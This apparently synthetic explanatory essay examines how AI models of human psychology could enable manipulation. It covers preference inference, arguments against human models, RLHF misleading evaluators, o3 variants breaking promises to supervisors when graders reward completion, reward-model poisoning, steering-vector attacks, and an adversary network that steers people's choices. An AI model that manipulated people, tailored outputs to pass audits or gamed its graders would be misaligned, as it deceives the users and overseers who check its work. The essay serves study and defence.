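# Deep models of human psychology as a source of manipulation capability

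## How knowledge of people could become power over them

Value research is the study of what people want, what they would want after reflection, and how their choices depart from these wants. Economists do it when they estimate how much commuters would pay for a shorter journey, and engineers do it when they decide which posts a social network shows to each user. AI developers have a further reason to do it, because a system that acts on someone's behalf needs some account of what that person wants, and most people could not write one down. Delegation means letting an AI system do part of this research in place of human researchers.

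A system that does such work needs a human model, meaning any representation it uses to predict what people think, want, approve of or do. The model need not resemble a theory of psychology. Examples include a table that links the hour of the day to the chance of a purchase, and whatever lets a chatbot guess that a user would like a shorter answer.

The worry is that research on human values could also make manipulation easier, because someone who knows what a person wants, what mistakes they make and what changes their mind also knows a good deal about how to manipulate them. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, two AI safety researchers, took this seriously enough to argue that the field should look for ways to build AI without human models. But doctors and teachers also routinely learn people's weaknesses, and most use that knowledge to help them.

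### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any communication intended to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. The term does not imply wrongdoing, since a doctor who shows a patient a worrying scan is also persuading. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason.

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) turned that idea into a definition of manipulative AI output. An output is manipulative if it is likely to shape what someone believes, prefers or does by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in a way that is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Rational persuasion may be just as effective, but it relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The harm of manipulation therefore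 lies partly in the process, even when the result is good, such as someone getting fit. Rational persuasion can also cause harm, for example if a sound argument for a healthier diet leads to an eating disorder. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that manipulation and rational persuasion are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite good evidence and shame a client's body in the same session.

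*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) keeps this framework and distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which alters the setting in which someone chooses. It treats deception as the special case of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

Philosophers have had more trouble defining manipulation. Robert Noggle surveys their attempts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, with a major revision in March 2026). A definition that requires manipulation to escape its target's notice excludes nagging and guilt trips, which people commonly call manipulative, while one that covers every non-rational influence includes dressing up for a job interview. Noggle's own proposal, from a 2025 book, is that manipulation works by inducing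 a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or a disproportionate fear, or it may be akrasia, which means choosing against one's own better judgement. On this account, a message that contains nothing false can still manipulate if it works by catching someone at a weak moment. Philosophers still dispute whether all manipulative pressure works through weakness of will.

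Covert nudges that benefit their targets are a hard case for any of these accounts. Suppose a cafeteria manager puts fruit at eye level without telling anyone why, and customers eat better as a result. Defenders of nudging point out that something has to go at eye level. Noggle replies that passengers on a crowded subway car are bound to bump into one another, but this doesn't entitle one of them to shove a rival out of the door. There is no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. On the mistake account, the manager probably isn't manipulating customers who want to eat better, because taking fruit is no mistake for them. Under the definition from El-Sayed and colleagues, the answer depends largely on whether reaching for the nearest thing counts as degraded decision-making. The benefit to customers doesn't settle whether the nudge is manipulative, which is a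 problem for anyone who hopes to distinguish helpers from manipulators by their results.

### Why choices do not reveal values on their own

Researchers studying what people value usually start with what people choose. The simplest rule is that people like best what they choose most often.

Suppose Nora buys a slice of cake every afternoon. She may love cake and be happy with the habit, or she may wish she didn't buy it but give in each day at the bakery window. The sales record is the same either way. A baker can decide how many slices to stock without knowing which is true, but someone who wants to do right by Nora has to consider the difference.

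An example with invented numbers shows how one record can have two sources. Psychologists often describe temptation by hyperbolic discounting. In a simple version, a pleasure or harm that lies *d* days ahead counts for only 1/(1 + *d*) of its full size. Suppose cake gives Nora 6 units of pleasure immediately and some harm, in regret and ill health, a day later. If the harm is 2 units, she values the cake at 6 − 2/2 = 5 at the counter, and its value is still positive when she considers it a day beforehand. If the harm is 10 units, each slice leaves her 4 units worse off. She still buys it, because at the counter its value to her is 6 − 10/2 = 1, but a day earlier the value is 6/2 − 10/3, or minus a third, and she means to abstain. She buys cake every day in both cases, so the record is the same.

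To tell them apart, the researcher needs a model of errors, which describes how and when choices go wrong, and some evidence from outside the bakery, such as whether Nora would order cake for the week ahead or takes the long way home to avoid the window. Once fitted, the model also shows when her choice will change. Her two feelings balance when 6/(1 + *d*) = 10/(2 + *d*), which gives *d* = ½, or twelve hours. The tempted Nora says no to cake if asked more than twelve hours ahead, and yes if asked closer to the time. A friend who knows this can help her keep to her preference by getting her to settle the next day's plans the night before, while a bakery can use the same knowledge to sell her cake by sending the coupon in the afternoon.

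Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, ran this kind of inference on a computer. Their simulated agent walks around a small grid with a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut store. The program compares many possible agents, which differ in their tastes, their beliefs about what is open, how steeply they discount the future and whether they foresee their own temptation, and infers which of them would probably have taken the observed walk. In one test, the agent ate donuts on two of three outings. On the other, it reached the cafe by a longer route that avoided the donut store on the shortest path. A program that did not model temptation inferred that the agent preferred donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. The program that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe.

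Fifty people judged the same outings, and 54% of them thought the cafe was preferred. The margins are small, the human result is statistically hard to distinguish from an even split, and a toy grid is far simpler than a person's life. Still, changing only the model of errors reversed the preference inferred from the same data. Evans and colleagues also mention a daily smoker who wishes to quit. A model might predict that smoker's behaviour very well and still miss what the smoker values.

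More data would help with Nora, but only up to a point. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour is not enough to determine their values. The paper models a person as a reward function *R*, which scores actions by how much the person values them, and a planner *p*, which turns that reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, bias and foolishness. An observer sees only the resulting policy π = *p*(*R*), which is what the person does in every situation.

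Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is to choose a planner that outputs the policy whatever reward function it receives. So Nora may love cake and pursue it competently, or hate cake and be so perverse that she always does the opposite of what would serve her, or want nothing at all and buy cake by rote. The long walk home does not settle which is true, because it is one more piece of behaviour that all three explanations can account for.

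Scientists usually deal with ties like this by preferring the simplest theory, and here that makes matters worse. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a description. By that measure the absurd stories are among the simplest available, because they need little beyond the policy itself. If one reverses the sign of both planner and reward, the result is about as simple as the original, so simplicity cannot even separate a person's values from their exact opposite. A sensible story is probably much longer, because it has to spell out when each bias operates and how strongly. (They argue for that last point and do not prove it.)

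People nevertheless infer what others want all the time, and they often agree. The paper attributes this to shared assumptions about which wants are reasonable and which lapses are ordinary. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and no amount of observation can supply them. They also vary between cultures. Americans and Indians, for instance, have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Anyone who studies values has to make such assumptions, and the choice affects the findings.

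### What else a model of errors is good for

A sensible account of someone's errors holds a great deal of detail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted the price they would pay for goods. A full account would have to say why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and which people are most susceptible. With a planner and a reward function in hand, one can compute a person's regret in any situation *s*:

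regret in *s* = value of the best possible behaviour from *s* − value of what the person will actually do from *s*

Both values are measured by the person's own preferences. High regret shows a helper where help would do the most good, but it also shows where someone could override the person's preferences. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding someone's preferences as putting them in a situation where their own way of acting leads to high regret.

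A model of people's errors adds to what a manipulator could learn from records, because real records are never complete and the model carries over to situations that nobody has tried yet. In the donut test, the program that did not model temptation had to treat the cafe visit as noise, and its forecasts of later choices were vaguer as a result. Someone who knows why Nora buys cake at four o'clock can make a decent guess at how she would respond to a loan with no payments until January. Still, a good part of the danger lies in plain prediction, which is a fair objection to treating value research as specially dangerous. A bakery that only wants sales can learn from its till that coupons sell cake at four o'clock, without knowing what Nora really wants or regrets.

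Current systems are designed to infer this kind of motive. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that turns a person's computer use into plain observations, groups those that recur or clash, and has a language model infer a motive that would explain each group. It then repeats the procedure on the motives. Twelve people let the system observe them for at least four days. It concluded that one participant switched between platforms and browsed social media to manage difficult tasks, and could do so more often when the work felt uncertain. An assistant given this conclusion proposed breaking a project report into small tasks with scheduled breaks, while a comparison system proposed an outline. Over 35 tasks, participants rated the better-informed assistant significantly higher at meeting their underlying needs.

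A company that wanted more of this participant's time could use the same conclusion to send her notifications when her work was going badly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a feed could show less boasting to a user who is prone to compare herself with her peers, but the same filter could easily be reversed to show her more. They name surveillance and persuasion as a clear risk, and recommend consent, user control over data collection and openness about how the inferences shape what the system does. Their system also sometimes infers too much about people. Raters found its inferences much deeper than those of an earlier method but somewhat less accurate, scoring them 1.30 against 1.72 on a scale from −3 to 3.

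The common core of helping and manipulating fits on one line. Let *P*(*y* | *m*) be the predicted probability that a person responds to message *m* with response *y*, and let *U*(*y*) be the worth of that response to the sender. Then helper and manipulator both look for

the message *m* that maximises Σ *P*(*y* | *m*) × *U*(*y*), summed over all responses *y*

and they differ only in *U*. Experimenters have since used a learned model of human choice to steer real people in much this way. Personalisation, which means fitting a message to facts about the individual who receives it, sharpens *P* and leaves *U* alone. That agrees with what El-Sayed and colleagues write about it. They see little harm in personalisation as such, and think it perfectly proper to give someone with a history of burnout the reasons for a break that apply to them. It also makes manipulation more effective, because scaremongering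 works better on a person who is prone to anxiety.

If *U* scores only results, a helper following the formula will choose a frightening message or a half-truth whenever that brings the best result for the person. In an example from Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend could manipulate her into staying away. Many people would forgive the friend and still think that an honest way of helping her, if there was one, would have been better. A decent helper therefore has to rule out some messages however well they work, so *U* has to depend on the message as well as the response. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, if only results count, a robot that best served an irrational human's preferences would take control away from that human. They add that their formalism does not yet capture mental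 integrity or self-determination.

### The argument against delegation

Spelled out as an argument against handing value research to AI, the worry runs like this:

1. An AI that studies what people want has to learn how their choices depart from it, since choices alone fit any set of values.
2. A human model good enough for that purpose also predicts, at least roughly, how people respond to what they see and read.
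3. A system with such a predictor can search for the message that brings about a given response, whichever response that is.
4. The AI's findings reach people who will act on them.
5. Nobody can yet confirm that such a system selects its findings to inform those people and not to win them over.
6. So delegation gives a system of uncertain aims the means to manipulate the people who judge its work.

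The need for a model of people's errors is the best supported step in the argument. The step from knowing a person's errors to knowing which messages would persuade them has much weaker support. You can know that Nora's resolve weakens when cake is less than twelve hours away without knowing which sentence would change her mind about a tax reform. Much of the disagreement about delegation is over how far knowledge of people's errors also provides knowledge of how to persuade them.

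Confirming a system's aims is harder in value research than in most fields. An independent audit checks a system's output against something the system could not have fitted that output to. Sales forecasts can be audited this way, since anybody can wait for next month's sales. The claim that Nora does not really want the cake cannot, because rival accounts of what she wants predict the same sales. Asking her is not an independent check either, because people's reports of their own values shift even with the order of the questions, which the asker chooses. The reader is left to judge the finding by how convincing it is, and a system with a good model of people can predict what the reader will find convincing.

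Manipulation of this kind requires knowledge of the person, a channel of influence and an objective that manipulation would serve. A channel of influence is any route by which a system's output can reach and affect people, such as a chat window, a ranked feed or a report on a minister's desk. An objective is what a system's outputs are selected to achieve, a definition that deliberately doesn't require intention. Noggle discusses an algorithm that tries out notifications and page layouts and keeps those that increase purchases or time on the platform. It may well end up nagging users without anyone intending it. Philosophers disagree over whether this is manipulation proper, manipulation in a looser sense, or negligence by the designer. The algorithm also works by trial and error, with hardly any knowledge of people, so knowledge seems the least necessary of the three requirements, whereas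 even a perfect model of people can't affect anyone without a channel.

Separability is the question of whether value research can go ahead without creating a usable skill at manipulation, or without that skill being used. It divides into three questions, whose answers could well differ.

Knowledge of people may be partly separable from the skill of influencing them. Zhao and colleagues write that their system infers motives but lacks the theory of mind to predict how users see themselves. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another person knows, believes and wants, and a persuader would probably rely on it heavily.

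People can have the skill to manipulate others without using it, as any good therapist demonstrates. For AI systems, Akbulut and colleagues measure efficacy and propensity separately. Efficacy is how much a system changes beliefs or behaviour when it tries. Propensity is how often it uses manipulative techniques, whether or not they work. A system could in principle score high on efficacy and close to zero on propensity, and a developer who hoped to delegate value research safely would be counting on something like that.

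Overseers might find it hard to tell whether a system was using the skill. They could catch a false statement by checking it, but a true one that arrives at the right moment is harder to object to, and Noggle notes that even accurate information may manipulate through the selection of what to present. Every sentence in a report on Nora could be true, and the choice and order of the sentences could still manipulate the reader. The system may also be able to predict the reactions of the overseers who check the report for manipulation.

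## The proposal to build AI without models of people

If an AI system can manipulate people because it knows about them, its developers could try to leave that knowledge out. AI safety researchers worked out two versions of this idea in the years before chatbots. Both would restrict what a system knows, which is more drastic than restricting its goals or the people it can reach.

### The behaviorist genie

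Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the older version of this proposal on Arbital, an online reference work. Arbital uses "genie" to mean an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. Its article *Behaviorist genie* describes one that is forbidden to model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. It would understand materials and machines extremely well but have only a crude idea of the people who use them. The article compares it to the psychologists of B. F. Skinner's day, who thought it unscientific to talk about what goes on inside a mind.

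A system without a detailed model of its programmers would struggle to deceive or manipulate them. The restriction would also prevent it from simulating a person so faithfully that the simulation might itself suffer, a possibility that AI safety researchers call mindcrime.

Enforcing the rule looks very hard. The system would need a reliable way to recognise whenever it was about to model a person, including when it was modelling something people partly influence, such as traffic or prices. In one design, the system itself would detect these cases and hand them to the approved models. In another, human monitors would approve each new subject before the system could model it, which Yudkowsky noted would be a lot of work if a new subject came up every second. The rule might also need an exception for the programmers, so that the AI could understand some of their intentions without learning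 enough to manipulate them.

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of training from human feedback, commented on the page that it would be shocking if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, unless a very well-coordinated group was in charge and every reasonable alternative had failed. Christiano also doubted that the restriction made the problem much easier, because if developers can control a system only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in some other way. That seems right, but a faulty system may still do less harm if it knows little about people.

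### An audit the system cannot anticipate

Ramana Kumar, then at the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, at MIRI, published *Thoughts on Human Models* in 2019. They called for more practical work on safe artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) without human models, though not for a ban, because nearly all the practical safety work at the time included such models.

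Their main argument concerns audits. Suppose a city asks a powerful AI to design its transit system. The engineers first test the AI on data from made-up cities, then on stranger made-up cities, and each time it produces a sensible-looking design with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the engineers should go ahead with the real city depends a good deal on whether the AI has a human model. People want, on reflection, a good transit system, but the engineers can only check whether a design looks good to them in the time they have. An AI that knows nothing about people can hardly aim to make a design look good to them, so a design that looks good probably is good. But an AI with a model of human approval may have designed the system to pass the engineers' inspection.

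Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose half of the AI's designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The probability that an approved design is good is then

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

If the AI knows what inspectors look for, and 80% of its bad designs now pass, the probability falls to 0.45/0.85, or about 0.53. The city then learns almost nothing about whether a design is good from the fact that it passed inspection.

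Knowledge of people could also improve the designs, since people will have to ride the trains. If it raised the share of good designs from 50% to 80%, an approved design would again be good with probability 0.82, so the city might do just as well with the AI that models people. But the inspection would add only two percentage points to the initial 80%, so nearly all of the city's confidence would rest on the AI, which is uncomfortable when the AI's aims are in doubt.

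Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam. Your score is a fairly good measure of how much you know if you study the material, but if you study past papers, it measures how good you are at passing the exam. The higher the score is in that case, the less it reflects your knowledge of the material.

Leaving out the human model doesn't make an audit fully independent. When inspectors reject a strange design, engineers adjust the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may be left with a version whose faults the inspectors happen to miss. This is outer-loop optimisation, in which people select designs by revising the system from outside. In-loop optimisation occurs when the system itself searches for designs that score well on its model of human approval. Kumar and Garrabrant expect in-loop optimisation to be much stronger because it operates far more often. For example, a team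 may reject twenty versions in a year, while a program can compare millions of designs overnight.

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the original model until it scores well with the reward model. Because the reward model predicts human judgments, it is a model of people. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an early case, in which researchers used 60,000 human comparisons to train a model to summarise text. The raters wanted to work fast, and a summary that copies its source is quick to check, so the model learned to copy. On news articles, only 2.5% of its sentences were new, against 96.7% in summaries written by people. The raters preferred the copying, but the researchers thought the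 raters were wrong. Still, the training evidently did some good, since by the researchers' own check 29 of 30 copied news summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 before the training.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported a more worrying result. They trained a model to win approval for its answers to questions about long passages, then gave people three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. The training barely improved the answers, yet in one version of the experiment people accepted wrong answers 65.1% of the time, up from 41.0% before the training. This would come close to demonstrating the audit argument directly, but the result may not be valid. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic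 and very easy to game. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They dispute that this experiment showed a model learning to mislead people, but not that training on human feedback creates an incentive to do so.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give firmer evidence that systems fit their behaviour to their judges. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs. Some copies got documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and others got the reverse. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.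 Copies of the late version broke the promise 87% of the time if their documents implied that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if the documents implied that it rewards honesty. For copies of the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

This is bad news for an auditor, because a system that follows the grader and a system that follows its developers behave identically as long as the grader and the developers agree. But it only partly supports the remedy Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind. The grader in these experiments was a program, so a system can apparently learn to suit its grader without knowing much about people. A ban on human models would therefore also have to cover models of every other grader.

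### Bugs, reversed signs and the alignment paradox

*Thoughts on Human Models* also argues that developers could have a correct theory of safe AI and still write faulty code. Kumar and Garrabrant expect the very worst outcomes of such mistakes to require the system to have information about people. In their toy example, the code has a plus where there should be a minus. A system meant to solve puzzles would then fail at puzzles, but a system that accurately represents human preferences would pursue whatever people most want to avoid.

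OpenAI's researchers made this mistake in the GPT-2 project, when a code change reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the term that keeps the model close to ordinary language, so the prose stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the training had finished. OpenAI called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The model could be that bad only because its training included detailed information about what people disliked.

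West and Aydin (2025), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, extend the thought from accidents to attackers. Their claim is that the better developers align a model with human values, the easier it may become for somebody else to turn it against them, because a model that is to avoid the bad has to represent the bad. Inside a language model, the state of the network at any moment is a long list of numbers, or vector. Suppose that someone puts to it a question *x* about Vladimir Putin. The state just before a pro-Putin answer, *v*⁺, differs from the state just before a neutral answer, *v*, by roughly the same amount whatever the question:

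*v*⁺(*x*) ≈ *v*(*x*) + *C*

An attacker with access to the network can add *C* to produce propaganda or subtract it to produce the opposite slant. West and Aydin expect *C* to become more accurate as training separates good answers from bad more cleanly.

Attackers without that access can still use a long enough prompt to make a model adopt an evil persona, or train a second model, a "value editor", to rewrite its answers. The well-behaved model will help produce the editor's training data. ChatGPT refused to rewrite a sentence so that it justified Putin's attack on Ukraine, but it removed the justification from a slanted sentence when West and Aydin asked. An attacker can collect many such pairs and train the editor to turn the neutral version into the slanted one.

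West and Aydin sketch these attacks but run no experiments. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, have since shown that a small amount of training data can reverse a reward model's preferences. They trained two leading reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as the better one. Before training, one of the models scored the harmful answer higher in none of 799 test pairs. Afterwards it did so in 86.0% to 97.3% of pairs from the seven fields outside its training, while losing only about five points on a standard benchmark. A control model, trained on the same number of pairs to prefer politer medical advice, still chose the sound answer about nine times in ten. The reversal was less complete on open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, where the harmful answer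 won 17% or 37% of the time, depending on the training field.

A fault like this in a reward model could spread to every system trained with it. The result also partly fits the paradox. The ordinary language models from which the reward models were built initially preferred harmful advice more often than the reward models did, about a quarter of the time, and the same 1,000 pairs shifted them less, to 71% at most. But the two kinds of model also differ in how they work and how their preferences are measured, and the experiment did not compare a better-aligned model with a worse-aligned one of the same kind.

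### How close is understanding to manipulation?

Kumar and Garrabrant's best-known claim is that modelling people lies very close to manipulating them "in design space". Design space is the set of AI systems that engineers could build, and the distance between two systems reflects how serious a mistake would turn one into the other. Since the first powerful system may differ a little from its plans, everything near the intended design ought to be safe. But close to a system with an accurate model of people is a dangerous one that uses the same model to hide its activities, find holes in its overseers' security or manipulate them. The formula for choosing a message shows how short the distance can be, because a helper and a manipulator differ only in how much they value each response.

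However, the closeness between understanding people and being able to manipulate them does not show how likely a system is to manipulate them. A pharmacist's knowledge is also very close to a poisoner's, and people still trust pharmacists to fill their prescriptions.

In a February 2021 discussion of human models with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant put the point differently, explaining that closeness was mainly about what overseers can tell apart. With twenty years of hard work, overseers might learn to look inside a system and tell whether it is thinking about physics or about people. Garrabrant saw no hope of their learning to tell a system that models its overseers in order to serve them from one that models them in order to manipulate them. If so, it makes sense to forbid all modelling of people, because somebody might be able to enforce that rule. This argument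 is better than the one about distance because it needs no claim about how often helpful systems go wrong. The pharmacist example doesn't answer it either, since customers can find out what the pharmacist gave them.

Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to oversee in systems whose work is close to manipulating people, but was much more hopeful about oversight in general. Shah mainly argued that how much a system models people depends chiefly on its task, and much less on where its feedback comes from. Human trainers could in principle produce a system that is superb at physics but knows little about people, while a system for sales or marketing will model its customers however one trains it.

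Garrabrant argued that overseers often judge how a system reached its answer as well as the answer, and that this feedback contains a lot of information about the overseers. Shah agreed and guessed, with an admittedly made-up number, that it might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, while adding perhaps 1% in marketing. Shah's concession matters for any plan to keep a scientific AI ignorant of people while people supervise its reasoning.

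But without that supervision, a system has to discover how to reason on its own, and it may reason in ways that nobody can follow. Shah thought such a system would be safer than the alternative while it was only somewhat smarter than people, but much more frightening beyond that. If it had goals of its own, it would probably seek resources, and in doing so it could learn about people very quickly, without anyone having trained it to care what they want. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the approach forever.

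They still disagreed at the end. Garrabrant regarded the two risks as different in kind, was satisfied with neither path, and wanted researchers to explore both. Shah thought the path with human oversight was over a hundred times more likely to work, but also thought it was worth pushing AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales. Their disagreement is largely about whether people will be able to see what an AI is doing with its knowledge of them, which the conversation could not settle.

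### What a system without human models could do

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it isn't obvious how anyone would get to a good future using an AI that knew nothing of human wants, even if it could prove any theorem or build anything atom by atom. Somebody would have to turn each useful task into a precise problem that makes no reference to people, and such specifications tend to leave out things that people care about. The usual remedy is to let the AI work out what its users meant, which requires a model of humans.

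The AI would also learn some things about people without its developers intending it. It is hard to state a transit planning problem without describing the passengers, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever designed it. A developer who wants an AI to match human thinking may also have to copy parts of that thinking, and human preferences along with them.

Shah had made a more general objection when the essay came out. If each piece of information about what people want halves the number of things an AI might do, twenty pieces cut a million possibilities down to about one. Shah argued that the most useful AI has the most of this information and interprets it correctly, and so understands people very well. On this view, a developer who keeps the information out limits how useful the system can be, and a competitor who leaves it in will build the better product. Christiano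 had expected much the same of the behaviorist genie.

### After language models

Kumar and Garrabrant remarked that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people. The developers of the leading systems trained them on human text. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model, in its first and longest stage of training, learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing by all sorts of authors and becomes a "mixture of personas" that can imitate any of them. Having some idea of what the writer wants helps the model continue a complaint or a love letter convincingly. These systems therefore contain human models before anyone trains them to be helpful, and later training also rewards them for winning the approval of human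 raters.

Aydin and West, who co-wrote the paper, had also written *The AI Alignment Paradox*. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted a system to lack knowledge of people, but Aydin and colleagues would keep that knowledge and rewrite the training text as the experience of a single "I" who reads books, talks to a kind grandfather and learns right from wrong. They hope this would make knowledge, skills and values much harder to separate. So far this is only a proposal. If it worked, a system could know a great deal about people and still be difficult to turn against them.

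Narrower versions of the older idea remain. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes "STEM AI", which would work only on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Despite the doubts about the general plan, Shah cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as proof that an AI can do some superhuman science without modelling people. Later designs for general-purpose models keep part of the idea by filtering the training data or limiting the system's ability to act.

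None of this carries over easily to value research. If how much a system must model people depends on its task, as Shah argued, value research is at the high end, because its goal is a model of people. Arbital concedes that its restriction would block many obvious ways of finding out what people value. The audit argument is also strongest here, because findings about values are so hard to audit independently. Applied consistently, the proposal would limit AI to physics and engineering and leave the study of values to people. Garrabrant acknowledged that this postpones the problem, since human values have to shape the future at some point.

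Models too crude for manipulation might still let a system study values, which would preserve part of Yudkowsky's idea of an approved class of models, but they may be hard to find. The one-line formula for Nora's temptation is about as crude as a model of a person can be, and it was as useful to the bakery as to her friend.

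## A model of human choice used to steer choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) steered people's choices using a crude model of their behavior. The model was a small neural network that predicted what a person would do next from what that person had just done and seen. It contained no account of what people wanted or regretted. The researchers trained a second program to exploit the network, then tested that program on 660 people online. The experiment thus used a model that predicted people's choices to search for ways to steer them.

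### From predicting to steering

The procedure starts with people doing a task under ordinary conditions. A recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of everything that has happened so far, learns to predict each person's next action. After every trial it updates the summary with the person's latest action, the reward it brought and what is now on the screen. From the summary it computes a probability π(*a*) for each possible action *a*, and training adjusts the network to minimise

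*L* = −Σ log π(*aₜ*), summed over all people and trials

where *aₜ* is what the person actually did on trial *t*. The sum is small when the network gave high probabilities to the actions people took. Dezfouli and colleagues call the trained network the learner model. By current standards it is minute. Dezfouli and colleagues used ten units for one task and three for another.

The experimenters then freeze the learner model and train a second network, the adversary, against it by reinforcement learning (trial and error to maximise a score). On each trial, the adversary receives the learner model's summary and sets what the simulated person will get or see next. It scores when the simulated person does what the experimenters are targeting. Because training maximises the score over the whole session, the adversary can learn to make a concession early if that raises its total score.

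The adversary practised on the learner model instead of on people. Practising on people was possible in principle, but it would have been slow because the adversary needed hundreds of thousands of practice steps. The same learner model can be used to train any number of adversaries with different goals.

In the last stage, a real person does the task. The learner model follows the person's choices instead of making its own, updates its summary and passes that to the adversary, which sets the next reward. This is the same kind of search as the one for the best message, but spread over a whole session. The learner model supplies *P*, the predicted response, and the adversary's score is *U*.

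### Two squares with equal rewards

In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) devised the first of the three tasks for a public competition. A person clicks on one of two squares 100 times, and after each click sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each click, a program decides which squares hold a reward. It must place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the session, and its goal is to get the person to click on one square, the target, as often as possible.

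Equal rewards would seem to leave the program little to work with. But people never see what was under the square they didn't choose, and a standard model of learning called Q-learning shows how much room that leaves. A Q-learner keeps an estimate *V* of what each square is worth and updates only the one it has just chosen:

*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

Here *r* is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and α sets how fast the learner updates its estimates. The learner picks the left square with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(*V*left − *V*right))), where β sets how closely its choices follow its estimates. Suppose α is 0.5, β is 2.5 and both estimates start at 0.5. One reward on the left raises that estimate to 0.75, one unrewarded choice on the right lowers the other to 0.25, and the learner now goes left with probability 0.78. If the program then puts a reward on the right, the learner has a 78% chance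 of missing it. If it does, the program has used up one of the rewards it must place on the right without raising the learner's estimate of that square.

The adversary learned this strategy without being programmed to use it. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to data from 484 people who had played in Dan and Loewenstein's study, then ran simulations with the adversary. It began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, it spaced those rewards out to save some for later, and it assigned the other square's rewards to trials when the person was unlikely to choose that square. If the person switched to the other square, it briefly rewarded the target more often. One simulated person tended to try the other square, find nothing and go straight back to the target, so the adversary placed the other square's rewards on the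 trials right after those visits.

When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose the target 70% of the time, though one might expect 50% from equal rewards. Every reward they saw was real, but the clicks they saw were a badly skewed sample. If manipulation works by inducing a mistake, as Noggle holds, the adversary manipulated anyone who concluded that the target was more rewarding.

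### Slips and trust

The adversary has much less control and information in the second task. People see a long series of shapes and must press the space bar for a common "go" shape and hold back for a rare "no-go" shape. Of the 350 trials, 90% are go trials, and the adversary can't change that proportion. It can only choose the order of the trials, and in this version it receives no information about how the particular person is doing.

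Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on 770 people who saw the shapes in random order, then tested the adversary's order on 139 others. Those 139 made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random order. People in the training data had made more errors on no-go trials late in the session, and the adversary moved more of those trials towards the end. It couldn't put them all there, because a burst of no-go shapes would have kept people alert. Two extra errors is a small effect, but the analysis excluded anyone who made 32 or more, and reordering shapes is a very weak means of influence.

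The third task is a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and can send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee can return any part of the total. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. In data from 232 people who had played with a trustee that repaid at random, investors usually sent more after a generous repayment.

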